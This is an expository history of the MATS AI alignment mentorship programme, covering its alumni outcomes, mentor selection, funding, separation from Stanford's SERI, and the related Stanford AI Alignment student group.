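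The programme's results are hard to interpret. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of alumni from the first four cohorts. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment, either in a job or internship (49 per cent) or independently (29 per cent). That is a good result, but fewer than half of the alumni replied, and people chosen for their ability and commitment might have done nearly as well without MATS.

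### The objection to growing fast

Some people in AI safety thought programmes like MATS could do harm. Kidd recalls a memo against "mass movement building" that made two main points. Newcomers who didn't understand the subject would publish bad ideas, and the public might take these up. And because the field was so young, whatever the first programmes taught would shape it for years.

Kidd disagreed with parts of the memo but took the worry seriously. His 2023 reply, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, answered three versions of that worry.

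One criticism was that MATS trained more researchers than the field could employ. Kidd answered that alumni were creating jobs. Three had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. He also expected more funders to arrive. He counted alumni who went back to universities or industry as successes if they did more alignment work or gained skills for it, a standard that would make it hard for the programme to fail. He later told Haimes that everyone moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in summer 2022 but very few got jobs, as if they had come two years too soon, which gives the critics some support.

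Critics also feared that MATS would supply staff for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Kidd replied that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since only 10 per cent were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly in places where people already cared about AI risk, asked applicants difficult safety questions and paid less than an industry internship. He also estimated that one extra safety researcher was worth five to ten extra capabilities researchers, so the programme would do more good than harm even if a few scholars in each cohort went into capabilities research.

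That ratio is a guess, but the argument depends little on it. In the alumni survey, only one of 72 respondents (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities. It is harder to decide how to classify safety researchers at companies that also build the most powerful models, as Treutlein's employer does. The survey counts them as alignment researchers, but a critic might not.

The last worry was that scholars would copy their mentors' opinions. MATS told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without assuming the mentor is right. A month into the in-person stage, each scholar had to submit a plan that named the danger they were working on and explained how their project would reduce it. MATS also housed scholars with people from other mentors' groups, and several changed mentors when their interests changed.

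These measures probably helped, but other parts of the design had the opposite effect. In 2022 the organisers preferred new scholars to work on a mentor's ideas before their own, and the mentors wrote the questions used to select applicants. An applicant who thought a mentor's whole approach was wrong would have struggled to answer well.

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive. In a comment under the reply, MATS accepted that a small field working carefully and in sequence may be better if powerful AI is far off. If it is close, there is no time for that, and many people need to try different approaches at once. MATS had followed the second plan since summer 2022 because its managers already expected powerful AI fairly soon.

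### Choosing the mentors

Kidd said little in reply to the memo's other point, that early programmes would lock in the field's direction. MATS was vulnerable to this criticism because Kidd had chosen the summer 2022 mentors from people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the same Berkeley office. Looking back, he thought this was a "very arbitrary way" to decide the future of AI safety. The problem grew more serious when MATS got funding for 60 scholars.

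Kidd made a list of experts whose judgement he trusted, asked them which researchers MATS should work with, and later had them assess the researchers who applied. It isn't clear when this became a formal system. Kidd told Haimes that he had copied the way Open Philanthropy took advice "from the very beginning", but the winter 2023–24 retrospective still listed a mentor selection board as a planned change.

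Daniel Filan, who later ran mentor selection, described the process for winter 2024–25 in *MATS Mentor Selection*. MATS considered about 100 possible advisers, invited 30 and recruited 12, who came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. At least three advisers rated each mentor application, except one that arrived late. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to add variety. Filan called the system a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks the advisers, the advisers pick the mentors, the mentors pick the scholars, and the scholars often pick their own projects.

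The advisers' preferences visibly affected how applicants fared. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, did worse than other applicants. Those who test models for dangerous abilities, or work on ways to supervise them, did better. A committee can steer a field just as one person can, although a committee of 12 is less likely to have blind spots.

MATS's choice of experts also brought it closer to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Kidd said he had deliberately chosen the kind of experts Open Philanthropy would itself consult, and that the funder gave MATS more money over time because it liked this system. Haimes called this a possible red flag, since it could mean that MATS chose its research to please a donor. Kidd denied this, saying that Open Philanthropy had discussed research topics with MATS a good deal in the early days, but that MATS had made these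 decisions without consulting it for at least two and a half years. Even so, a funder has less need to intervene when the kind of experts it would consult are making the decisions.

At first MATS kept its advisers anonymous so that they could rate researchers honestly without fear of a backlash. One reader objected that outsiders couldn't judge a chain of trust from statistics about anonymous people, and suggested naming the advisers who were willing. MATS later published a partial list, but the individual ratings are still private.

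## How MATS and the student AI work became separate

MATS used SERI's name for about two years and dropped it in the second half of 2023. By then, other organisations provided most of what the programme needed. BERI had received the grants for the pilot, and from the third cohort onwards Open Philanthropy also paid the charity AI Safety Support. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, received Open Philanthropy money to provide an office and operations staff for scholars who continued their research there after Berkeley.

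| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Grant notice names SERI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension | Yes |
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort | Yes |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort | Yes |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension, third cohort | Yes |
| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth cohort | Yes |
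| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort | Yes |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS in general | No |
| After June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | No |
| 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | MATS in general | No |

None of this money went to Stanford. In November 2022, BERI and AI Safety Support received $3,585,268 for one cohort, about a million dollars more than SERI's five known grants combined.

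The June 2023 grants came to less than half as much, $1,669,782. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, wrote that a shortage of money had limited the number of scholars that summer, so the managers had to ration places among the mentors. (They first called the review a "postmortem", but changed the title after readers pointed out that the programme seemed to have gone well.)

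### A new name and a new charity

In its call for applicants for summer 2023, MATS still used SERI's name but described itself as a "joint initiative" of SERI and BERI, supported by Conjecture and AI Safety Support. Good Ventures' June grant record, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023), also names SERI. Its November record, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023), omits SERI and describes a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support. On 1 December the retrospective called the programme "MATS, formerly SERI MATS".

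The rest of the name also changed, from ML Alignment Theory Scholars to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The ampersand made the name more accurate. The programme had begun with theory instead of experiments, but by summer 2023 about a third of the scholars' final projects tested or demonstrated the behaviour of AI models, and a fifth studied the models' internal workings. The November grant also added interpretability and governance to the programme's subjects.

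BERI was the programme's fiscal sponsor before 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project with no legal entity of its own, so a new project can raise tax-deductible donations without first setting up a charity.

Sponsors do this in different ways. MAPS (2024), a charity for psychedelic research, accepts donations for a project, holds them in a separate fund and grants them to the people running the project. Others also take over much of the office work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is On the Rise* (2023) gives the example of Vote Early Day, a voting campaign whose director no longer had to run most of its back office.

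BERI (2024) described its main work as giving university research groups services that were "difficult or impossible" to get through their own administrations. It worked with 37 groups, and until 2023 it had only one full-time member of core staff. MATS was an obvious candidate for these services because it had to house dozens of people in Berkeley and pay them stipends, although most had no connection with Stanford.

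MATS dates its independence to 2024. Its published documents include a 2023 Form 990-N, the short annual notice that very small American charities file, so the new charity probably existed legally by the end of 2023. BERI sent it $1,000 on 29 January 2024, perhaps to test the account, and $499,000 four days later. By early June, BERI had sent two more payments of $500,000. BERI had probably been holding this money for MATS. Open Philanthropy then began to fund MATS Research directly, with the two grants in the last row of the table.

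### Why MATS left SERI

MATS had practical reasons to leave SERI, though neither the retrospective nor the grant notices explain why it left. Scholars lived and worked in Berkeley, across the bay from Stanford. In summer 2023 most of them had desks next to Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations, and mentors and speakers who worked there could easily drop in. Scholars from abroad could come as business visitors, on a B-1 visa or under the visa waiver scheme, so they did not need a university sponsor.

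Kidd told Haimes he thought his PhD had helped MATS win over Open Philanthropy, to which the program was "an unknown quantity", as had the contacts he made by moving to Berkeley and going to retreats. This is one founder's recollection, and Stanford's name might still have reassured funders, though it may have mattered more to applicants in the first year.

After leaving, MATS had to build for itself much of what a university already has. It now lists about 70 staff, including specialists in finance, human resources and security. Its board includes the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and the AI programme director of Longview Philanthropy, another funder of the field. Stanford does not appear in any board member's biography. MATS did not join another university. It explained in its notes for applicants that it sometimes supports mentors from UC Berkeley but is not formally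 part of the university, so it cannot give scholars student cards.

As a charity independent of Stanford, MATS could receive grants and hire people in its own name, but it still depended on SERI's main funder. Its cash donations reached $20.9 million in 2025. About 96 per cent of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, the Moskovitz family foundation that Coefficient Giving advises on grants.

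That affected its research. When a reader of the 2023 retrospective worried that MATS was neglecting more speculative work, a team member replied that its choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders", and asked for introductions to other large donors. Even if MATS no longer consulted Open Philanthropy about mentors, as Kidd later said, it could follow a funder's preferences without asking each time.

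SERI lost the largest programme that bore its name, and probably much of its visibility among alignment researchers. It probably did not lose money, because the grants for MATS had been going elsewhere. The split may also have helped SERI keep working on several risks, since a single MATS cohort could cost more than everything else SERI did.

### MATS in 2026

Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part in MATS and produced more than 220 papers, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page. It has offices in Berkeley and London, and Kidd told Haimes that it had added a third site in Washington, DC. MATS moved to three cohorts a year with its first autumn cohort, which ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026. It also opened a biosecurity track, returning to one of the four threats in the original Stanford course. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni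 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS had said that about 80 per cent of alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10 per cent had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Like the earlier alumni survey, these figures don't measure how many people would have entered the field anyway, and Kidd told Haimes that it is "still hard to see the counterfactuals".

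Rocket and colleagues asked the summer 2023 cohort what they would have done without MATS. Scholars could choose more than one answer. Half said independent research, 46 per cent said studying on their own and 41 per cent said working at a technology company. One would have worked remotely with the same mentor, and another would have supported research on making AI more capable. In an optional survey, 17 scholars compared their summer with the one they would have had without MATS. Eight thought they would have spent the time much less usefully, and nine somewhat less usefully. Most of the cohort did not answer, and people who have just finished a programme they liked are not neutral judges of it.

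Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, makes a stronger claim on MATS's website. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS, because founders have to know and trust one another, and the programme let them see each other's work before committing to anything. MATS chose to publish this testimonial, but Hobbhahn explains how the programme made the difference, which a percentage of alumni working in the field cannot show.

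### Stanford AI Alignment

The student group Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) began separately from MATS. Mukobi writes in *The Tree of Life* that, over the year before SAIA's founding, Stanford EA invited more AI speakers to its open Monday dinners, organised alignment retreats and ran an alignment reading group. Stanford EA also held a party to watch Rob Miles's AI safety videos.

Many people the organisers had never met came to the dinners after seeing an alignment speaker advertised on an email list. Some had heard of the EA introductory course and decided not to apply. Some existing members felt that Stanford EA no longer had room for causes other than AI. Others were convinced that AI was the most pressing problem but felt they lacked the skills or opportunities to do anything about it.

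In spring 2022 the organisers therefore split off a group solely for AI alignment. The split would let Stanford EA return to comparing causes and let the new group recruit students put off by effective altruism. Mukobi still wanted to select students who were reasonably altruistic and concerned about safety, so that the group would not just train people to build more powerful AI.

Mukobi had larger ambitions for the group and borrowed heavily from organisers at Georgia Tech and Harvard. He drew his plan for the 2022–23 academic year as a tree with soil, roots, trunk and branches.

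To reach all the students who might be interested, SAIA would write to university email lists and ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes. Anyone who came to the first session would get free food and books, a talk of about 20 minutes and a group discussion. They could join a reading group by leaving their name and email address.

The reading groups were the foundation of the plan. Most students would take the technical version of the Cambridge course that the first MATS participants had taken, and those more interested in policy would take the governance version. Mukobi expected many to leave once they found the work wasn't for them. He didn't want to lose the others to boredom or forgetfulness, so organisers would send reminders a day or two before each meeting, and students would write a question about the reading next to their names in a shared spreadsheet.

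Promising students who finished would become core members, the trunk of the tree. SAIA would "do everything we can to get you an impactful job" in alignment. Core members would meet individually and regularly with an organiser or someone in the field, work together each week after telling the group what they planned to finish, and start doing research while still at Stanford. The branches were the professional network they would later join, and Mukobi hoped that alumni would return to mentor new students.

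He then estimated how much work this would take. Each week an organiser would spend:

- 4 hours leading two reading groups of eight students
- 2.5 hours on five half-hour individual meetings
- 3.5 hours organising one event

That comes to 10 hours a week for 16 readers and five core members. At that rate, four organisers could support 64 readers and 20 core members. Mukobi called this a "very rough calculation" and would not have recommended the plan to a group with fewer than four part-time organisers unless an established EA group supported it.

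The estimate works for one term at most. If a quarter of the 64 readers became core members, they would fill 16 of the 20 places, leaving only four for the next term's readers unless organisers met members less often or found more help. The estimate also leaves no time for recruiting or preparation, although Mukobi said most of the critical work came before term started. Such estimates can be optimistic, as Jeyapragasan had found at Stanford EA, where he worked about twice his paid hours.

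Mukobi also answered some objections. He argued that if the field needed a few exceptional people, reaching more students was a good way to find them. He accepted that some students might go into capabilities research, but he thought that even if equal numbers went into capabilities and safety, the effect would be more good than harm, because capabilities research already had far more people. His main measure of success was the number of students who would not have entered alignment careers without SAIA. That number is as hard to establish for a student club as it is for MATS.

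In June 2023 Mukobi added a note saying that SAIA's first academic year had been "quite successful" but had "diverged significantly" from some of these plans. He did not say which plans. The document is therefore good evidence of what the founder intended, but not of what students did.

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) now describes its mission on the EA Forum as moving students into AI safety careers, building a community at Stanford and doing research that makes powerful AI go well. All three aims were already in the 2022 plan. SAIA has also involved non-students. One member of MATS's community team began his move into AI safety as a SAIA affiliate, after decades at Intel and Microsoft.

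### Did SERI hand over its AI work?

Mukobi hoped to make SAIA a "child organization" of SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety so that it could benefit from their reputations and connections. By July 2023 SERI was sponsoring a student AI safety club, according to the *Washington Post*. This suggests the hope was at least partly fulfilled, but it doesn't show that SERI gave the club a programme to run. Mukobi's plan describes SAIA taking over activities from Stanford EA and mentions no transfer from SERI.

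The reading groups come closest to a handover. SERI had one on AI safety in 2021, Stanford EA ran one in spring 2022, and SAIA planned to have nearly all its new members join one. But Stanford EA's students had started and run most of SERI's programming, so they could have moved a reading group from one organisation to another without a decision by SERI's directors.

The two groups of organisers also knew each other. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, who had started MATS at SERI, commented on Mukobi's plan before he published it.

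The only transfers of money to MATS on record came from BERI, which paid it $1.5 million in 2024 and $450,000 in March 2025. SERI had no MATS grants to pass on because Open Philanthropy had sent them to other organisations. MATS mainly took its staff, its mentors and its funder's goodwill with it.

SERI also kept working on AI. It still lists courses on AI safety and AI governance, and its symposia still cover AI. Mukobi, who has since left Stanford and works on AI governance, was a co-first author on a study of language models and military escalation. Luby's laboratory lists the study among its own and SERI's publications.
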